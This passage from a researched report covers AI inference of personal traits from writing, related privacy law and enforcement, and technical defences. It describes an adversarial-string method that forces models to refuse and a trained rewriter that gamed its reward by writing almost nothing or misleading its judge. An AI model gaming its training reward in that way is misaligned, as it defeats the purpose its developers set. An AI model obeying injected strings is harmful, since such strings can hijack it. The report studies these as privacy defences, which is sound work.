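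In California, the chatbot company can begin without asking anyone. Its privacy notice must disclose that it collects sensitive information and why, and it must let users limit how it uses that information. The right to opt out of targeted advertising probably wouldn't apply, because it covers advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses, and this company uses conversations on its own service. That right would apply if the company passed the label to another company for advertising elsewhere.

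The act also requires businesses to use data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to a purpose the consumer would expect or the business has disclosed. A user who asks for help with insomnia may not expect this to affect which ads they see, so the attorney general could challenge the practice on this ground. Individual users generally couldn't, because the act lets them sue only over certain data breaches. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, by contrast, lets people sue. It also explicitly covers health information that a company infers from other data, and usually requires consent.

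A more cautious company might scan for depression only to keep advertisements away from people who seem depressed, as OpenAI does for some sensitive conversations. On a strict reading of *Meta Platforms*, this scan also processes health data and needs an exception, because the prohibition applies whatever the purpose. The EU law that bans targeting people based on inferred depression may therefore also make it harder to protect them from advertisements.

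### Enforcement

There seems to be no published decision that penalises a company for inferring someone's personality from their writing. Regulators have mostly acted on how companies collected data, obtained consent or described their practices.

Ireland's regulator fined Meta €390 million in January 2023 for running personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram without a valid legal basis. In October 2024 the same regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million over its analysis of members' behaviour for targeted advertising. Norway's regulator fined the gay dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing user data with advertisers without valid consent, and reasoned that merely using the app indicates a person's sexual orientation. A Microsoft subsidiary received a record fine in 2026 over Grindr data, according to headlines collected in *Digitaler Omnibus*.

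Two European cases involved inferred beliefs more directly. LinkedIn let advertisers target people by the groups they had joined, which can reveal their religion or political views. It removed the option in the EU in 2024, after campaigners complained under the Digital Services Act and the European Commission asked questions. The Commission had used keywords on X to stop some people, including those interested in particular right-wing politicians, from seeing an advertising campaign for one of its own bills. The EU's data protection supervisor reprimanded it in December 2024.

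To get compensation under the GDPR, people must show actual damage as well as a breach, and few will go to court to do that over a hidden personality score. The CJEU set out this rule in 2023 in a case against Austria's postal service, which had used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour. One man had sued for €1,000 after finding that it had linked him to a party he disliked, which left him feeling exposed and insulted. The court also held that the damage need not be serious.

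In July 2025, California reached a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline, which had shared with advertisers the titles of articles people read. Some titles suggested that the reader had just received a diagnosis. California was acting against a very simple inference from text, based on what people read rather than what they wrote.

In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for giving users' health information to advertising platforms after promising to keep it private. In a case against the data broker Gravy Analytics, settled by January 2025, the agency treated selling sensitive inferences as unfair in itself. The company had inferred people's medical decisions and religious views from their movements. The same reasoning could apply to inferences from text, but different commissioners might not pursue it.

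### The industry's case and the remaining gaps

Businesses have a good argument that the EU's definition of sensitive data has no clear limit. After *OT*, lawyers quoted by LexBlog warned that it was unclear where to draw the line, and Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* predicted a significant impact on ordinary companies. For example, a restaurant that delivers a meal to a psychiatric hospital holds data that may reveal a patient's health. Ruschemeier, who strongly opposed the leaked amendment, agrees that it makes no sense to treat this restaurant like a platform that builds health profiles of its users.

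Strict rules also have drawbacks for people they are meant to protect. A company can't check whether its program misreads women or a religious minority without knowing, or inferring, who belongs to those groups. Small firms spend proportionately more on lawyers than Meta does. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, thinks the Omnibus has moved in entirely the wrong direction, and its *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* criticises the Council for backing away from simpler rules. American companies can also argue that such rules violate the constitutional right to free speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court relied on that right to strike down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing.

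The argument about unclear limits is a better reason for a narrower rule than for the leaked amendment. A rule could apply only when a company records a sensitive inference or treats somebody differently because of it. That rule wouldn't cover the restaurant, but it would still require the chatbot company to get consent.

Such a rule would be harder to enforce against software that learns by itself. An advertising system might find that a pattern of late-night messages predicts purchases of the wellness subscription, and show the ad to everyone who fits the pattern. Many of them might be depressed, but the word "depressed" would appear nowhere in the system. Under *Meta Platforms*, the company's lack of intention is no defence. Yet a user who asked to see their data would receive a list of numbers, and a regulator would have to test the system to learn what can be inferred from them. California's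 definition is weaker here, because the company could deny that it had drawn any inference "to create a profile".

None of these EU rules gives personality special protection. The GDPR covers it only as ordinary personal data, the Digital Services Act lets platforms use adults' personality scores for advertising with consent, and the AI Act doesn't count it as a vulnerability. Lawmakers could add psychological profiles to the bans on targeted advertising without redefining special category data. They would then have to decide whether to protect an inferred love of novelty as strongly as an inferred lack of self-control.

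## Technical and product safeguards

European regulators are unlikely to punish a stranger who profiles a forum from abroad. Writers can partly protect themselves by changing their text before anyone else reads it, and most of the technical research aims to help them do this. Once others can read the text, writers depend on companies to make their models refuse to infer traits and to keep their products from storing such inferences or using them to choose advertisements.

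### Why masking names leaves traits readable

Most anonymisation software masks certain kinds of words, such as names, places and dates. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) includes an invented comment by a school principal in Cape Town who loves Belgian beer. Microsoft's Azure text service replaced "Belgian", "school", "students" and several other words with asterisks. It left "yebo", which is Zulu for "yes" and common in South Africa, and GPT-4 guessed South Africa from the masked comment.

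Software that masks names, places and dates removes some obvious clues, but it misses terms like "yebo" and "hook turn", which are none of these. The researchers tested masking on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier study, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.7% on the original comments to 66.3% on the masked ones.

Masking is also weak against re-identification. In *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), an LLM wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, and other LLMs searched the web for the person behind each one. Wen and Li masked the names in a sample of interviews the models had identified, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. Replacing the identifying details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, but several models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

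### Guessing and rewriting in turns

Staab and colleagues' own method uses one LLM to find the clues and another to remove them.

1. The first model reads the text and tries to infer each trait the writer wants to hide, giving its reasons.
2. The second model receives these guesses and rewrites the passages they relied on. It may generalise but not invent, so "my husband and I" can become "my partner and I" but not "my wife and I".
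3. The first model tries again on the new version, without seeing the old one. The process stops when it can no longer infer any of the traits, or after a fixed number of rounds.

One example is a 2014 comment in which an invented 45-year-old looks back on school. The table shows one of its sentences in each round, along with GPT-4's guesses and the other clues to the writer's age.

| Version | How the sentence describes schooldays | Other clues left | Guesses |
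|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "teased bangs because everything's bigger in Texas" | Spice Girls, Madonna, the late 80s, shoulder pads, neon windbreakers | 43, 44, 45 |
| After round 1 | "big hair because everything's bigger where I'm from" | Spice Girls, shoulder pads, neon windbreakers | 38, 40, 42 |
| After round 2 | "a certain style because that was the trend" | Shoulder pads, neon windbreakers | 42, 45, 48 |
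| After round 3 | Unchanged | No specific ones | 28, 32, 35 |

Two rounds were not enough to hide the writer's age in this example. GPT-4's first guess was seven years off after the first round but only three years off after the second, even though the text then contained fewer clues. The Spice Girls were famous in the late 1990s, so the reference to them may have made the writer seem younger, and removing it left only the 1980s clothes as a clue. A wrong guess can therefore be luck, and it doesn't prove that the text is safe.

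On the real Reddit profiles, accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without seeing any guesses, five rounds protected the writers less than two rounds with guesses did.

The remaining 41.6% partly reflects what guessing without evidence can achieve. Sex accounts for 244 of the 863 labels, so guessing it by coin toss would get about 14% of all the labels right. Some of the rest is information that is hard to remove without changing what the text is about. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still name the writer's country in 46.1% of cases, but the city in only 1.3%. It could also guess correctly from a stereotype, such as that someone who discusses shades of lipstick is probably a woman, even if the rewritten text never directly indicates the writer's sex.

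Fifty people rated 200 anonymised texts, half rewritten and half masked. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored the rewritten texts at 0.89 for readability and the masked ones at 0.38. With extra rounds of rewriting, the score for preserving the original meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. A round with GPT-4 cost less than 3.5 cents per comment, and five rounds with a small Llama model cost about a fifth of a cent.

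A more important weakness is that this kind of rewriting probably does little to hide personality. Staab and colleagues tested the same eight facts as in their earlier study, such as age and location, and deliberately excluded writing style. A program that changes only the revealing passages will leave most of a writer's function words, which are among the better signs of neuroticism. The later methods described below were tested on the same eight facts, so their effect on personality inference is also unmeasured.

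### Rewriting on the writer's own device

Someone who sends a private message to an AI company to have it anonymised has already shared it with that company. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) therefore trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on the user's own device. During training, the model produced several rewrites of each text. A fixed copy of the model tried to infer the writer's traits from each rewrite and also scored its quality. The training then favoured the rewrites that best hid the writer's traits and scored highest for quality.

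The model kept finding shortcuts. It learned to write almost nothing, since an empty text reveals nothing, until the researchers required each rewrite to be between half and twice the original length. When they penalised only correct guesses, the model kept the clue and reworded it just enough to mislead the copy, but a stronger model could still recover the trait. The researchers then penalised any confident guess, right or wrong, and the model deleted the clue.

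The finished model removed substantially more private information than Staab and colleagues' method did with commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its overall balance of privacy and usefulness was about as good or better, so its rewrites presumably lost some meaning. The main tests used artificial comments from SynthPAI. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that repeated rewriting by small local models is prone to "utility collapse", in which the text loses much of its value to the reader.

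Researchers have tested most of these methods only against models that read the text, but a real profiler can also search the web. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a rewriter designed to protect against such searches. It masks the sensitive passages, writes replacements for those passages only, and tests the result against AI agents that search for the person. Most of the gain in protection seemed to come from treating a wider range of details as sensitive.

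### Text that makes a model refuse

A writer can rewrite a post to hide the clues, or add text that keeps the profiler's model from answering. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, TRACE-RPS, that does both. TRACE is a version of the guess-and-rewrite method that also picks out the words the guessing model relies on most. RPS adds a string of characters to the post to stop the model from answering.

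RPS finds that string by trial and error. It prompts an open model to infer a trait from the post and measures how likely the answer is to begin with "I". It then swaps random parts of the string and keeps a change if "I" becomes more likely. Once that probability is high enough, it does the same for a second word, "cannot" or "apologize". The search can take up to 10,000 attempts. In one published example, the result is a jumble of code fragments and half-words, including a misspelled request to begin with an apology.

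The table shows how often three models inferred the right trait from a set of artificial comments. GPT-4o did the rewriting.

| Defence | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 57.1% | 71.2% |
| Rewriting only | 20.2% | 18.5% | 26.7% |
| Added string only | 1.7% | 0% | Not tested |
| Rewriting and added string | 1.5% | 0% | Not tested |
| Added string only, after a filter | 23.6% | 33.9% | Not tested |

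The claim that TRACE-RPS cuts accuracy from around 50% to below 5% is based on these results. Each refusal counts as a wrong answer, so accuracy can fall below chance. A profiler who guessed at random after each refusal would be right about 13% to 14% of the time.

The bottom row shows the more serious problem. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o remove anything odd from the text before the Llama models read it, the models regained much of their accuracy, and ordinary rewriting protected the writer better than the added string did. A profiler could easily add such a filter, and might do so anyway to clean up scraped text.

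Evidence that a string tuned on one model works on another is limited. A string tuned on three Llama models together also reduced the accuracy of two newer, smaller Llama models to 6.9% and 0%, but these models are closely related. Qwen 2.5, from a different company, tended to infer the trait even after it had begun to refuse, so the researchers tuned a different string to push it towards a wrong answer, which reduced its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%. They used only rewriting against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because tuning a string requires access to the model's word probabilities.

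A forum post can also stay online for years, and the writer can't tune the added string against models that don't exist yet. Developers train newer models to ignore instructions hidden in the text they read, because criminals use such instructions to hijack AI agents. That training would probably make the string less effective. The researchers report that the post keeps 98% of its meaning by an automatic measure, but it would look odd to other forum users, who would see a comment about haircuts that ends in gibberish.

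### Keeping what the message needs

Rewriting can also remove the point of a message. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with a program that first identifies a post's purpose, such as expressing a feeling or sharing information. The program then lists the clues to each trait and uses the post's purpose to set a limit on how much the post may reveal about that trait. Finally, it removes or generalises the clues that the purpose doesn't require.

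If a commuter only wants to complain about a long wait, the program can drop the words "hook turn", which suggest that the commuter is in Melbourne. But it has to keep them if the commuter is asking who has right of way during a hook turn. No rewriter can hide a trait when the writer needs to share the information that reveals it.

On one set of Reddit-style texts, the method reduced a guesser's overall accuracy from 65.0% to 35.3%, slightly better than the 36.5% for Staab and colleagues' method, but it didn't reduce accuracy on income. It scored higher for usefulness, at 0.923 compared with 0.789. On SynthPAI, it protected people less well than Staab and colleagues' method, leaving accuracy at 41.0% compared with 33.4%.

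The usefulness score partly measures how many of the original words survive, so it favours methods that change little. Azure's masking with asterisks scores higher (0.833) than Staab and colleagues' rewrites, although human readers found the masked texts far harder to read. The advantage in usefulness may therefore be smaller than it looks.

Questions to a chatbot are easier to rewrite than posts, because the chatbot often doesn't need to know who is asking. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that turns personal questions into general ones. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" One version made 94.4% of the questions less personal, and another did so for all of them.

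That result is weaker than it sounds because it comes from about 36 questions, and GPT-4o judged only which of two wordings attributed less to the user. Nobody tested whether a model could still infer the trait. Someone who asks ten general questions about quitting cannabis from the same account reveals nearly as much as someone who writes "I". The researchers judged that the answers stayed useful for 87% to 91% of the questions. A general question would work less well when the answer depends on the person's age or symptoms.

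### Refusals and usage policies

The large AI companies prohibit some profiling in their usage policies. OpenAI's policies, revised in October 2025, forbid profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. They also forbid classifying individuals by personal traits, including by inferring sensitive ones. Anthropic's September 2025 policy is narrower on this point and prohibits scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent. Google prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

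A policy protects people only if the company can recognise a violation. Yan and colleagues point out that requests to infer a trait don't resemble requests for bomb-making instructions, so they don't trigger the model's safety training. Their standard prompt proposes a guessing game about the author of some comments. A stalker could send it, but so could someone checking what their own post reveals before publishing it. The model receives the same words in both cases and can't check who wrote the comments.

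Refusing every request to infer traits from writing would also disable some of the best protections, such as Staab and colleagues' method, which needs a model to guess the writer's traits. A company could instead monitor each account for suspicious patterns, such as submitting comments by thousands of different people, but there seem to be no published tests of how well this works. A profiler might also avoid detection by spreading the work over many accounts.

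Wen and Li tested a milder measure: adding privacy instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). This reduced how often the model correctly named the person from 75.1% to 21.6%. However, in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had found it in its search results, so an agent that saves those results would have stored it. And 58% of the answers that withheld the name described the person's distinguishing details, from which a user could easily work out the name. A company that checked only the final answers would miss both problems.

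The instructions protect people only from users who can't change them. A profiler who builds a separate application can leave them out of its system prompt. Anyone can also download an open model and run it where no company sees the requests. Two open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five best configurations at identifying the people in Wen and Li's interviews, with accuracy of 47% to 48%. Refusals by commercial models may therefore stop casual misuse but can hardly stop a determined profiler.

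### What a product shows and remembers

A chatbot company has more control over its own product than over what strangers do with public posts. It can start by showing users what it has inferred about them. ChatGPT already lets people read its saved notes, but those notes may not include every estimate the model makes. Chen and colleagues found estimates of users' traits inside a Llama model. They built a dashboard that displays these estimates during a conversation and lets the user change them. Researchers have tried such displays only in small studies, mainly to learn how people react, and haven't shown that they reduce profiling.

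A warning before the user sends a message could be more useful than a list afterwards. Attribution Shield predicts the note that ChatGPT would save from a question, and the researchers rated 78% to 84% of its predictions as very close to the real notes. But a message that reads "this suggests you are depressed" could reveal the inference to anyone else looking at the screen, and it may upset someone who isn't depressed.

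A company could also leave memory off until the user turns it on. ChatGPT now creates nearly all of its notes without the user asking, so this default would stop most of them. Users would, however, have to repeat things such as a food allergy. No published experiment has measured how many people would turn memory on, or how much less a company would infer about those who didn't.

Turning memory off also helps less if the company keeps the conversations. To estimate what ChatGPT could have saved, Dash and colleagues had other models write a note for every question in their data. These notes contained a good deal that ChatGPT's own notes did not, and 32% to 35% of them included personal data, compared with 28% of ChatGPT's. A company that stores the chats can produce such notes at any time, so deleting old conversations protects users more than turning memory off. Deletion also has limits,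 because a small part of someone's history is often enough to infer their gender or country.

### Keeping traits out of advertising

The simplest rule would let companies match advertisements only to the current topic. ChatGPT already works roughly this way for people who turn personalisation off, so the rule is technically feasible. The company would lose some revenue if personalised advertisements sell better. The topic of a question can still reveal a trait, but the rule would prevent a company from combining months of conversations into a profile.

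A company that wants to keep personalised advertisements could instead promise to keep inferred traits out of the system that selects them. This is mostly a proposal, although some companies exclude certain sensitive subjects. It is also hard to do, because deleting a field labelled "anxious" isn't enough if the system receives a list of numbers summarising the user's conversations, which may still encode the trait. Chen and colleagues used probes to find users' traits in numbers that nobody had labelled.

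An auditor could use the same technique to test whether the promise holds. Using questionnaire scores from consenting users, the auditor would train a probe to predict neuroticism from the numbers that the advertising system receives. If the probe did no better than chance on new users, that would be some evidence that the trait was absent from the numbers, though a better probe might still find it. If the probe succeeded, the company would have to remove more information. No chatbot company has published such a test of its advertising system.

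### Outside audits

Outside researchers can already use donated chat histories, as Dash and colleagues did, to study real conversations without relying on the company's description of its product. But these histories contain only what the company includes in the download, and that study was limited to regular users with at least 100 conversations. People who donate their chats may also differ from those who keep them private.

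Test accounts can show how a system treats different people. The Youth AI Safety Institute used them to find that ChatGPT's age prediction missed testers who wrote like 13-year-olds. Auditors could also use them to look for personality targeting, by comparing the advertisements shown to accounts with a history of worried messages with those shown to accounts with a history of cheerful ones.

Such a test would need many prompts. Suppose advertisements promising "peace of mind" make up 30% of those shown to the worried accounts and 20% of those shown to the cheerful ones. An auditor would need about 290 advertisements from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If about 26% of prompts produce an advertisement, as in SE Ranking's test, the auditor would need roughly 1,100 prompts per group. These should be spread over many accounts, since one account's history could affect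 every advertisement it receives.

A difference would show that the accounts' histories affected the advertisements, but not why. The system might have inferred anxiety, or it might have matched the word "sleep" in an old conversation. To tell which, auditors would need access to the company's internal records. They would also need permission to publish what they found. Companies have good reasons to limit that access, because the records contain other people's private conversations. Auditors could work on the company's own computers with data from consenting users and take away only totals. That would protect the conversations, but the company would still decide which systems the auditors could examine unless a regulator had the power to choose.
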